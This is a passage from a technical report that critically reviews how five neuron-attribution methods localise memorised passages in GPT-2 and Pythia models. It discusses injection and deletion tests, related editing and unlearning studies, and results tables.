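A neuron is *open* on a given draw if its multiplier is above zero. This happens when $s_i$ exceeds 1/12, which is the same as

$$\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} > -\theta_i - \beta \log 11.$$

Since $u_i$ is uniform, the probability of this is

$$P(m_i > 0) = \sigma(\theta_i + \beta \log 11).$$

With $\theta_i = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the term $\beta \log 11$ is about 1.60 and the neuron is open with probability 0.83. The penalty adds up these probabilities, so the full objective is

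$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{mem}}(p, s)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i + \beta \log 11)$$

where the expectation is over the noise. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the expected number of open neurons, and it has a simple gradient that requires no sampling.

Unlike Slimming's L1 penalty, which depends on the size of a multiplier, this penalty depends on whether a neuron is open at all. Two reliably open neurons therefore incur about twice the penalty of one, whatever their multipliers, and turning a useful neuron down to 0.83 no longer reduces the penalty. If neurons are purely on or off, the expected loss is also linear in each neuron's probability of being on when the others are fixed, so no intermediate probability can give a lower loss than both 0 and 1. This favours settling each neuron either on or off, though training may stop before every neuron has settled.

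The starting value of $\theta_i$ affects how quickly a neuron can open or close during training. The penalty's gradient is $0.14\lambda$ at $\theta_i = 0$ but only $0.0014\lambda$ at $\theta_i = 5$, so with plain gradient descent, neurons that start almost certainly open would take a very long time to close. Neurons that start almost certainly closed would be slow to open, because at $\theta_i = -5$, 97% of draws give a multiplier of zero and no gradient from the memorisation loss, even if the passage depends on the neuron.

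### The final score

After training, Chang and colleagues drop the noise, the temperature, the stretch and the clip, and score each neuron by

$$A(i) = \sigma(\theta_i).$$

The table compares the score with the distribution of sampled multipliers at $\beta = 2/3$. The score is neither the probability that the neuron is open nor a typical multiplier.

| $\theta_i$ | Multiplier exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Score |
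|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.95 |

Louizos and colleagues also remove the noise and the temperature when they use a pruned network, but they keep the stretch and the clip:

$$\hat{m}_i = \min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\theta_i) - 0.1))$$

That suits pruning, where the network has to run with the final multipliers. It would create ties in a ranking, because every neuron with $\theta_i$ above about 2.4 would get exactly 1. The plain sigmoid always gives a higher $\theta_i$ a higher score, so the program can pick the top 82 neurons in each layer even if 200 are almost always open. The order among those 200 may not mean much, because once a neuron is reliably open, its exact $\theta_i$ may depend as much on how long training ran as on how important the neuron is for the passage.

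### When enough is too few

The four-neuron example has few enough masks to compare directly. Suppose the multipliers are exactly 0 or 1 and each neuron kept adds a penalty of $\lambda$. C contributes nothing, so the best mask never includes it. A and B are interchangeable.

| Neurons kept | Margin | Loss | Total cost, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total cost, $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 3.049 |
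| A | 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.713 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.927 |
| A and B | 5 | 0.007 | 0.207 | 0.807 |
| A, B and D | 6 | 0.002 | 0.302 | 1.202 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the best set is A and B. Switching off both in the full model puts the rival token ahead by 2, so this set also works as a deletion set. But with A on, adding B lowers the loss by only 0.307, so if $\lambda$ is above 0.307, the best mask keeps A alone or B alone. If it keeps A, removing A from the full model leaves a margin of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the model still recites the token. The mask correctly identifies A as enough when B is off, but the deletion test removes A while leaving B on.

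The fixed quota can partly make up for this. At $\lambda = 0.4$, B's benefit still falls short of its penalty by less than D's does, so training should lower B's $\theta$ more slowly, and B may well finish second. A quota of two neurons would then find the pair. The noise may also help, since B becomes more useful on draws that close A. But this effect fades as A becomes reliably open, and a backup neuron that fires only when A is off then looks no better than C.

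*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem in terms of logic gates. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that carries out a task. In an AND gate, the next component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour includes every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one to each AND gate. So the two searches can give different answers even when both work perfectly. For greedy recitation, A and B behave like inputs to an OR gate.

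Chen and colleagues conclude that learned masks, trained in the usual way to preserve the model's output, only partly recover OR gates, while methods that estimate each connection's effect from a single gradient miss them entirely. They propose a second search in the opposite direction, which starts with corrupted activations and looks for the connections that must stay corrupted to prevent the behaviour from returning. In the toy model, where "corrupted" means switched off, this search would return both A and B. The connections that only the second search finds belong to OR gates, and in the models they examined, these gates mostly joined backup paths for the same function.

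How often real models have such backups seems to depend on the task. The name-completion circuit is a clear case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described it, reports that in the intact model only four of its eight backup heads closely resembled the heads they would replace. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such replacement for a circuit that tracks whether something is alive. After removing the circuit from four models, the researchers repeated the search on what remained and recovered almost nothing. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections. Memorised passages could resemble either case, and a mask trained only to preserve recitation can't show which.

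### Training a mask for removal

One remedy is to train the mask for removal from the start. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did this for small sets of related facts in GPT-2, such as "A cafe is a restaurant". Their mask marks the parts to remove, and its training objective has four terms. The first spreads the remaining model's predictions for the missing word as evenly as possible across the vocabulary. The second and third keep its predictions close to the original model's on other facts and on ordinary text, and the fourth keeps the removed part small.

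They also used the concrete distribution, but rounded the result with a straight-through estimator instead of stretching and clipping it. The bias this introduces may be tolerable. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), the source of their masking method, points out that the errors don't build up, because each gradient path passes through at most one estimator.

Bayazit and colleagues tried masks over individual weights and masks over neurons. In the smallest GPT-2 model, removing 1.4% of the weights in the upper half of the network raised average perplexity on the target facts from 162 to about 753. Removing the same number of random weights raised it by only 24. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.5, and on other facts it hardly changed. The neuron masks suppressed the target facts more strongly, but they also raised perplexity on other facts by 22, compared with 8 for random neurons. They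 suspect that neurons serve too many purposes for a neuron mask to separate one set of facts from the rest. If so, this would limit all five methods in this report, since they all select whole neurons.

Even a mask trained for removal is not unique. Repeating the search for the same facts with different random seeds produced weight masks that shared only 3–4% of their combined weights. For three sets of facts, removing the weights in one mask raised perplexity on the target facts by 379 on average, while removing the union of three masks raised it by 1,984. Removing only the weights common to all three masks raised it by 8. Neuron masks overlapped more, at 34–44%, partly because they were larger. A weight's absence from one mask is therefore poor evidence that the facts don't depend on it.

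They also trained a mask with an objective much closer to Hard Concrete's, which required only that the selected weights express the target facts. Removing those weights suppressed the facts in the full model, so in this case redundancy did not stop a set chosen for sufficiency from also working as a deletion set. But the removal also damaged other facts, perhaps because the set included weights that the model needs to express any fact of this kind.

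### Tuning

Chang and colleagues found both Hard Concrete and Slimming sensitive to their settings. Hard Concrete has two settings that Slimming lacks, the temperature and the starting value of $\theta_i$. The researchers tuned the settings for each model on five sequences, which they left out of the main evaluation. The collections held 505 sequences for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The paper doesn't give the chosen values, but the published code runs Hard Concrete through ready-made scripts that presumably contain them.

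The example used earlier to compare Zero-Out and Slimming shows why a good $\lambda$ can be hard to find. In a three-token suffix, A and B together support one token, while E and F each support one of the others. B lowers the loss on its token by 0.307, but the loss is averaged over the three tokens, so B lowers the average by 0.102. E and F each lower it by 0.062. With on/off multipliers and $\lambda$ between 0.062 and 0.102, the best mask keeps just A and B. Below that range it also keeps E and F, and above it, it drops A or B. Over 48 tokens, B would lower the average by only 0.006. The right range therefore depends on the passage, and five sequences are a small sample from collections that include poems, code and mailing addresses.

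In a small test on two sets of facts, Bayazit and colleagues found that similar choices had large effects. Tripling the weight of the term that protects ordinary text left perplexity on the target facts only 17 above its original level. When they tripled the weight of the suppression term instead, perplexity rose by an average of 12,516 (682 for one set and 24,351 for the other).

Activations and Zero-Out have no settings of this kind, and integrated gradients has only its number of steps, which made no difference when changed. The mask methods could therefore benefit more from tuning, and some of their advantage in the comparison may depend on it. Anyone applying them to a new model would first need a few passages that the model is known to have memorised, and a way to measure success on them.

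## The injection test, where the right neurons are known

Nobody knows which neurons in a pretrained model are responsible for a given licence or poem, so there is no correct list to compare a method's list against. Using one method's list as the standard would be circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026), because it would only measure how far the other methods agree with that one. A successful edit does not prove that the location was right either, since retraining the wrong weights can also change a model's output.

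Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding which neurons store a sentence. They pick a small set of neurons at random, train only those neurons' output vectors on a new sentence, and count how many of the chosen neurons each method finds.

### Planting a sentence

The sentences come from *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), a dataset of Wikipedia sentences about entities, sorted by the year each entity originated according to Wikidata. Chang and colleagues used 156 definitions of entities that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All four models had trained on text released before 2021, so none could have memorised these definitions.

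For each one-sentence definition, the program takes a fresh copy of the pretrained model and randomly selects 1% or 0.1% of the output vectors across all layers combined. It then fine-tunes (trains further) only those vectors on that definition until the average loss per token falls below 0.05. This gives 156 models for each setting, each with its own definition and set of injected neurons.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Injected at 1% | Injected at 0.1% |
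|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 36,864 | 369 | 37 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 307,200 | 3,072 | 307 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 327,680 | 3,277 | 328 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 524,288 | 5,243 | 524 |

Even the smaller share is a lot of storage for one sentence. In Pythia-6.9B, each output vector has 4,096 numbers, so training changes over two million numbers in total.

The first token of the sentence is the prefix and the rest is the suffix, so the training loss is the same as the memorisation loss. A loss of 0.05 means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 95%. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and therefore a loss of at least 0.69, so a 30-token suffix with a loss of 0.05 can contain at most two such tokens.

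If $\Gamma$ is the set of injected neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the top $k$% that a method selects in each layer, its score is

$$\text{recall at } k\% = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

averaged over the 156 sentences. Chang and colleagues set $k$ to one, two and five times the share of injected neurons. Random selection finds about $k$% of them.

At the smallest $k$, even a perfect method would miss some injected neurons, because they are drawn from the whole network while the method selects the same number in each layer. With 0.1% injection, GPT-2 has about three injected neurons per layer on average, but some layers have five or six and others have none. Selecting three per layer can find only about 78% of them. Selecting five times as many neurons as were injected practically removes this limit, but at least four fifths of the selected neurons must then be wrong.

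### What the methods found

The table gives recall at 0.5%, in per cent, after injection into 0.1% of the output vectors.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| Slimming | 94.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 90.9 | 31.9 | 26.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Activations | 51.5 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
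| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All five methods do far better than chance, but a method with high recall can still select many wrong neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete selects roughly 1,630 neurons, including about 284 of the 328 injected ones, so only about one in six of the selected neurons is correct.

Zero-Out has no results for Pythia-6.9B. It needed 8.5 hours for an 80-token passage, and at that rate 156 sentences would have taken about 55 days on one graphics card.

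Scores are much lower when 1% of the neurons are injected and the list is no longer than the number injected, as this table of recall at 1% shows.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
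| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The longer list explains only part of the difference between the tables. When each list is as long as its set of injected neurons, Hard Concrete's recall on Pythia-2.8B is 48.5% with 0.1% injection and 34.3% with 1%, even though random guessing's recall is ten times lower with 0.1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of vectors has to store the sentence in a more concentrated form, which makes each vector easier to find.

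### Does one ranking hold throughout?

Chang and colleagues report that this test and their deletion test rank the methods in the same order. Hard Concrete is first, slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out, integrated gradients and Activations. Their injection test results, which cover 24 combinations of model, injection share and $k$, support only part of that ranking.

The mask methods took the top two places in all 24 combinations. Chang and colleagues also tested whether each mask method beat integrated gradients by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Slimming passed all 24 tests. Hard Concrete passed 23, failing only on GPT-2 with 0.1% injection and the shortest list, where most methods scored between 53% and 59%.

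The ranking of the two mask methods is less clear. Slimming beats Hard Concrete in eight combinations and ties with it in one. On the Pythia models, Slimming tends to do well with short lists and fall behind with longer ones. With 1% injection in Pythia-2.8B, for example, it scores 37.0% against Hard Concrete's 34.3% at the smallest $k$, but 61.5% against 72.1% at the largest. Slimming may fall behind because its mask reduces many neurons to exactly zero, leaving them tied for the remaining places in a long list.

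The claim about Activations is the weakest. Activations beats integrated gradients in nine combinations, including all six for the Pythia models with 0.1% injection. On Pythia-2.8B at the largest $k$, it scores 52.5% against 30.2%, with standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be noise. Activations also scores almost twice as high as Zero-Out there. Chang and colleagues' significance tests don't compare these methods with each other.

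Integrated gradients has a higher average recall than Activations over all 24 combinations, 28.7% against 22.1%. Without GPT-2, the smallest model, Activations is ahead, with 23.3% against 20.8%. The results therefore don't justify ranking Activations last for larger models, particularly since it takes only 0.3 seconds per passage on Pythia-6.9B.

Zero-Out usually outperforms integrated gradients on the two GPT-2 models, but integrated gradients does better in all six combinations on Pythia-2.8B.

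### What the design favours

Chang and colleagues don't explain why Activations does well on Pythia, but the test's design limits the possible reasons. Injection trains output vectors and doesn't change $W$, which determines how strongly neurons respond to their input. Training a neuron's output vector can't change that neuron's own activation, because the vector affects the running state only after the activation is computed. The activation changes only if injected neurons in lower layers change the neuron's input. Activations multiplies the activation by the length of the output vector, so it can detect an injection mainly when the vector has become longer.

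How much a vector changes depends on how strongly its neuron fires on the sentence. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output at position $t$, the gradient for the output vector is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t h_{i,t} \, g_t.$$

A neuron whose activation is zero at every position gets no gradient, so its vector stays the same. Under plain gradient descent, a weakly active neuron's vector changes less, and its low activation then scales down what that change adds to the running state.

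For example, suppose the rest of the network puts a rival token ahead by 3, and training can change the output vectors of two neurons. Both vectors have length 3 and initially contribute nothing to the margin, but one neuron has an activation of 3 and the other has an activation of 0.1. Training continues until the correct token is ahead by 3, when the loss is just under 0.05.

| | Strongly active neuron | Barely active neuron |
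|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 0.1 |
| Length of output vector after training | 3.60 | 3.001 |
| Contribution to the margin after training | 5.99 | 0.007 |
| Activations score before training | 9 | 0.30 |
| Activations score after training | 10.8 | 0.30 |

The first neuron is now responsible for practically all of the memorisation, yet its score has risen by only 20%. An uninvolved neuron with an activation of 4 and a vector of length 3 would score 12 and rank above the first neuron. With fewer vectors to train, each would have to change more, which should make Activations more accurate, and its recall does rise when the injected share drops to 0.1%. But this reasoning doesn't explain why Activations does so much worse than integrated gradients on GPT-2.

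The answer key counts the second neuron as correct even though removing it would make no practical difference, so a method that leaves it out loses recall. An optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, could change the neuron's vector more, but the low activation would still limit the neuron's contribution.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some injected neurons may not contribute. They argue that a model is more likely to need all the available vectors to memorise the sentence when only 0.1% are available, and they point to the higher recall in that setting. This is reasonable for neurons that are active but redundant, but drawing fewer neurons at random doesn't make each one less likely to be inactive on the sentence. In GPT-2, the two mask methods find about 94% of the injected neurons, so few can be undetectable. In GPT2-XL they find at most 69.5%, and recall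 alone can't show whether the missed neurons contribute or do nothing. Switching off only the missed neurons and checking whether the model still recites the sentence would help to settle this.

The test can also mark useful neurons as wrong. To recite a definition, a model still needs unchanged neurons that help it produce ordinary English. Zero-Out may rank one of these highly because the recitation gets worse without it, but it takes up a place on the list and can't add to recall.

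The mask methods may benefit from the way injection spreads a sentence over many neurons. Training adjusts all the selected vectors together, so removing any one of several hundred may have little effect. Zero-Out's results fit this explanation. With lists five times as long as the injected set, it finds 90.9% of the injected neurons in GPT-2 when there are 37, but 53.8% when there are 369. In Pythia-2.8B it finds 26.6% of 328. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison within GPT-2 is more informative.

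### More sentences, other seeds and a global ranking

Chang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of sentences by adding definitions from 2022 and 2023, for a total of 328. They also repeated the original test with different random seeds, so that each sentence went into a different set of neurons. No recall score changed by more than 2 percentage points in the first check or 1.5 in the second.

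These checks make it unlikely that the GPT-2 results came from an unusual set of sentences or a lucky draw of neurons. But both left out Zero-Out and used only GPT-2 with 0.1% injection, where Activations is clearly last. They don't test the ranking on the larger models, where it no longer holds.

A third check, on all four models, ranked neurons across the whole network instead of using a quota for each layer. Recall mostly fell, in some cases sharply, even though a single ranking seems to match the design better, since the injected neurons come from a draw over all layers. With 0.1% injection and the longest list, recall dropped from 29.7% to 6.0% for integrated gradients on GPT2-XL, and from 82.3% to 55.8% for Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B.

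The reason, according to Chang and colleagues, is that all the methods give higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a global list contains hardly any from the upper layers. The injected neurons are spread over the network, so such a list misses many of them. For most of the methods, neurons near the bottom probably score higher because a change there can disrupt more later layers. With integrated gradients, a layer whose removal badly disrupts the prediction also has a larger total to divide among its neurons. The activations method ignores later layers, so its high scores at the bottom must come from larger activations or longer output vectors there.

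A quota for each layer suits the injection test because the random draw spreads the right neurons roughly evenly across the layers. The neurons that store a passage memorised in pretraining may be spread unevenly.

Even the lead of the mask methods is less secure in the global results, though Chang and colleagues describe these as consistent with the main ones. On GPT-2 with 0.1% injection, Zero-Out beats Hard Concrete by 57.4% to 51.2% with the shortest list and by 81.7% to 77.4% with the next. Slimming is ahead of both, and its recall with the shortest list rises from 58.9% in the main results to 62.7%, perhaps because a global list can include more than three neurons from one layer.

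### How similar is this to pretraining?

Chang and colleagues use the ordinary language-modelling loss to imitate how models learn in pretraining, but the rest of the procedure is quite different. The model trains on one sentence repeatedly, with no other text in between, and nothing penalises changes that disrupt other predictions. If a definition begins with "The", for instance, training pushes the model to recite the whole definition after that single word. In pretraining, the many other sentences that begin with "The" would counteract this.

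Boglioni and colleagues criticise the test for this lack of general text. Without such text to constrain it, training can change the injected neurons' output vectors in conspicuous ways, which might make those neurons easier to find.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) produced memorisation under more natural conditions by leaving all weights free to change, so their procedure gives no list of correct neurons. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia models on the original data and inserted new 256-token sequences at intervals, such as once every 50,000 examples. In their main comparison of models and checkpoints, the inserted sequences made up less than 0.04% of the training data. They also trained a control model from the same starting point without the new sequences.

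Their control model could also correctly predict about 25% of the tokens in sequences memorised by a 160-million-parameter model. Definitions of new entities contain predictable words too, so an injected sequence need not depend entirely on new storage. The injected neurons may contribute little to predicting those words.

The gap may be wider for text that a model memorised naturally. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed from the pretraining data every verbatim copy of 1,000 sequences that the language model OLMo-2-1B had memorised. A model trained on the altered data could still complete a significant fraction of the sequences word for word. Licences were especially common among the memorised texts, and they exist in many slightly different versions. The injection test may be easier than the real task in this respect, because a sentence about something that didn't exist when the model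 was trained is more likely to be stored separately.

Pretraining also places no restriction on where a passage is stored. It can change attention weights, and it can change $W$ so that a neuron responds specifically to the passage. A method based on activations would be more likely to find such a neuron than one whose output vector alone has changed. Good recall on planted sentences therefore shows that a method can detect one kind of storage, which may not be the usual kind.

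LACUNA, a test by Boglioni and colleagues, resembles pretraining more closely but still fixes the location in advance. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using a mixture of ordinary text and private details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups, and each group's data could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which included attention weights. Ordinary text could update all weights. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed little.

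Boglioni and colleagues used LACUNA to test unlearning methods, which change a model's weights to make it forget. They did not test the five attribution methods. They scored each weight by the size or direction of its change, then measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set would score higher than one from outside it. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods reached 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A method that was told the correct weights reached 0.915. It also made the model forget the addresses well, and they were harder to recover by further training.

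Knowing the location may be less useful in other settings. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) injected facts into known parts of Qwen2.5-7B and built a method that correctly identified the storage location in 17 of 18 blind comparisons. The paper then compared two ways of removing 36 facts, changing the model's own weights and training LoRA, a small set of added weights. LoRA worked better for 35 of the facts, and the storage location matched the better intervention in only 17 of the 36 cases.

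## The deletion test on naturally memorised text

The injection test covers only sentences that researchers planted. For text that a model memorised in pretraining, there is no correct list of neurons to compare a method's choices against. Chang and colleagues therefore had each method choose neurons for a passage, set those neurons to zero and measured how much of the passage the model could still predict. No method both erased the target passage and left other text intact. The mask methods erased the most, and integrated gradients did the least damage to other memorised passages.

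### Collecting the passages

EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, has published the exact batches of text the models saw in training. Chang and colleagues drew 102,400 sequences at random from those batches and applied the memorisation filter described earlier, with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Between 500 and 1,000 sequences passed for each Pythia model, less than 1% of the sample, and they kept 505 per model. The examples they print are mostly text that appears on many web pages, such as a publisher's contact details, an appeal for donations and the welcome message of a Pokémon fan site.

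They also had to remove near-duplicates, which were common even though the training data had already been deduplicated. They compared sequences by their shared runs of five words or tokens, and kept only the sequence the model reproduced best from each group of near-copies. Without this step, erasing one copy of a donation appeal would also erase the other copies, and the test would count that as damage to unrelated text.

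The same search found fewer than ten usable sequences for GPT-2 XL, perhaps because OpenAI had cleaned its training data carefully. The researchers then looked for likely candidates by hand, including famous poems, Bible verses and ordered lists such as the signs of the zodiac. They collected 105 sequences, 31 of them from the earlier extraction study of GPT-2, and set each prefix and suffix by trial and error. Because the GPT-2 XL and Pythia results come from quite different kinds of text, differences between the results may have little to do with the models.

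Without the five tuning sequences, the test uses 500 passages for each Pythia model and 100 for GPT-2 XL.

### What the test measures

The main measure is the share of suffix tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{s}_t = s_t\}, \qquad \hat{s}_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid p, s_{<t})$$

The intact models score between 98.8% and 99.7%, so a fall of 50 points means the model has lost about half the suffix. The second measure uses the same teacher-forced predictions as accuracy. It is the edit distance between the predicted suffix and the true one, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. It gives more weight to long tokens and depends on how much a wrong token differs from the correct one.

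For each target, Chang and colleagues compute both measures on the target and on all the other memorised sequences in the collection. They also measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text, using 2,048 random sequences of 128 tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and the intact Pythia-6.9B scores 5.24. A method that had merely broken the model would do well on the target but badly on the other memorised sequences and ordinary text.

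### Why the test removes neurons instead of editing them

Many earlier studies checked a location by editing it, assuming that if changing certain weights changes the model's answer, the answer must have been stored in those weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this inference unreliable in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and Chang and colleagues cite their result when they argue for separating localisation from editing success.

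Hase and colleagues used *causal tracing* to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly. For example, in a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the procedure adds random noise to the vectors for the university's name so that the model no longer answers "Spain". It then restores the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks. The more the probability of "Spain" recovers, the more information about the fact those blocks carry.

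The researchers then used ROME, which rewrites the output weights of a single feed-forward block, at each of nine layers to make the model give a false answer such as "Sweden". At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly worse for facts that causal tracing had placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

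These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, one of which was to lower the probability of the true answer. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

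Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones worked far better than 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edits by training, random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these single-head edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

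Retraining a model to forget has the same weakness. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to forget facts about fictitious authors while changing only 10% of the output vectors. Changing randomly chosen vectors gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than changing vectors chosen by Activations. To rule out poor localisation as the cause, they planted the facts in known vectors, much as in the injection test. Retraining those vectors was not significantly better than retraining the same number of random ones with any of four unlearning methods.

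The oracle that Boglioni and colleagues built, which changed only the correct weights, seems to contradict this, since it forgot well and resisted relearning. However, their main comparison is with methods that have different training objectives. Lee and colleagues varied only the region and kept the objective the same, so their experiment better tests whether location matters. It is also more artificial, because only the planted facts shaped the chosen vectors while the model learned them.

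In all these experiments, training could give the edited components a new function, whereas zero ablation only removes what a neuron was contributing. Random controls show this difference, since editing random heads or random output vectors worked as well as editing located ones, while zeroing a random 0.5% of neurons lowers accuracy on the target by at most half a point.

Ablation shows only that the model needed a group of neurons, not that they stored the passage. The neurons that matter most in a deletion test may not be the best ones to retrain. Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they located facts by zeroing parts of the model's internal state instead of restoring them.

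### Results for lists of equal length

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the target sequence and on the other memorised sequences, and how much perplexity rose on random text. The percentages in the headings are the share of neurons removed from every layer except the bottom one.

| Model and method | Target, 0.1% | Target, 0.5% | Others, 0.1% | Others, 0.5% | Perplexity, 0.1% | Perplexity, 0.5% |
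|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | | | | | | |
| Hard Concrete | 34.6 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Slimming | 30.5 | 57.8 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Zero-Out | 29.8 | 46.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.8 | 40.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Activations | 14.8 | 29.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| **Pythia-2.8B** | | | | | | |
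| Hard Concrete | 29.0 | 53.2 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Slimming | 17.4 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Zero-Out | 14.8 | 25.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.7 | 30.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Activations | 13.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| **Pythia-6.9B** | | | | | | |
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 57.7 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
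| Slimming | 24.1 | 48.7 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 32.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 26.8 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

All five methods find neurons that matter far more to the target than to other passages, so each has some success at localisation. When the 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons selected by Hard Concrete (about 2,500) are deleted, the model gets about 28 more of the target's 48 tokens wrong and about 7 more in the average other passage. Perplexity on ordinary text rises by a tenth. Deleting the neurons selected by integrated gradients adds about 16 wrong tokens in the target and 2 in the average other passage.

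Chang and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is the best at preserving unrelated text. It preserves other memorised passages best in every column of the table. It also preserves random text best, except at 0.1% on Pythia-6.9B, where it raises perplexity more than any other method.

### How much of the passage is gone?

After the neurons selected by Hard Concrete are deleted, Pythia-6.9B still predicts 42% of the target's tokens correctly. The test uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the model may not be able to recite that much unaided.

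The problem is worst for the damage to other passages. An average loss of 14.7 points could mean that the model has completely lost about one passage in seven and still recites the rest, or that every passage now contains about seven wrong tokens and the model might not be able to recite any of them. Rerunning greedy decoding after the ablation and counting how many passages still passed the original filter would have distinguished these cases.

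A model that had never seen a passage would still predict some of its tokens. Huang and colleagues' control model predicted about a quarter, and a larger model might predict more. Most of the remaining 42% of tokens may therefore never have depended on memorisation. Chang and colleagues don't measure how many tokens a model would predict without having seen the passage, so the fall of 57.7 points might represent anything from a little over half of the memorised content to nearly all of it.

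### Comparing methods at similar erasure

Comparing methods using neuron lists of equal length is awkward, because a method that erases more of the target usually does more damage elsewhere too. Someone who wants to remove a passage cares about the damage done for a given amount of erasure. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons erases about as much from the Pythia models as integrated gradients does with 0.5%.

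| Model | Hard Concrete, 0.1%: target | Hard Concrete, 0.1%: others | Integrated gradients, 0.5%: target | Integrated gradients, 0.5%: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 34.6 | 2.4 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.0 | 3.7 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 29.2 | 3.8 | 32.3 | 4.9 |

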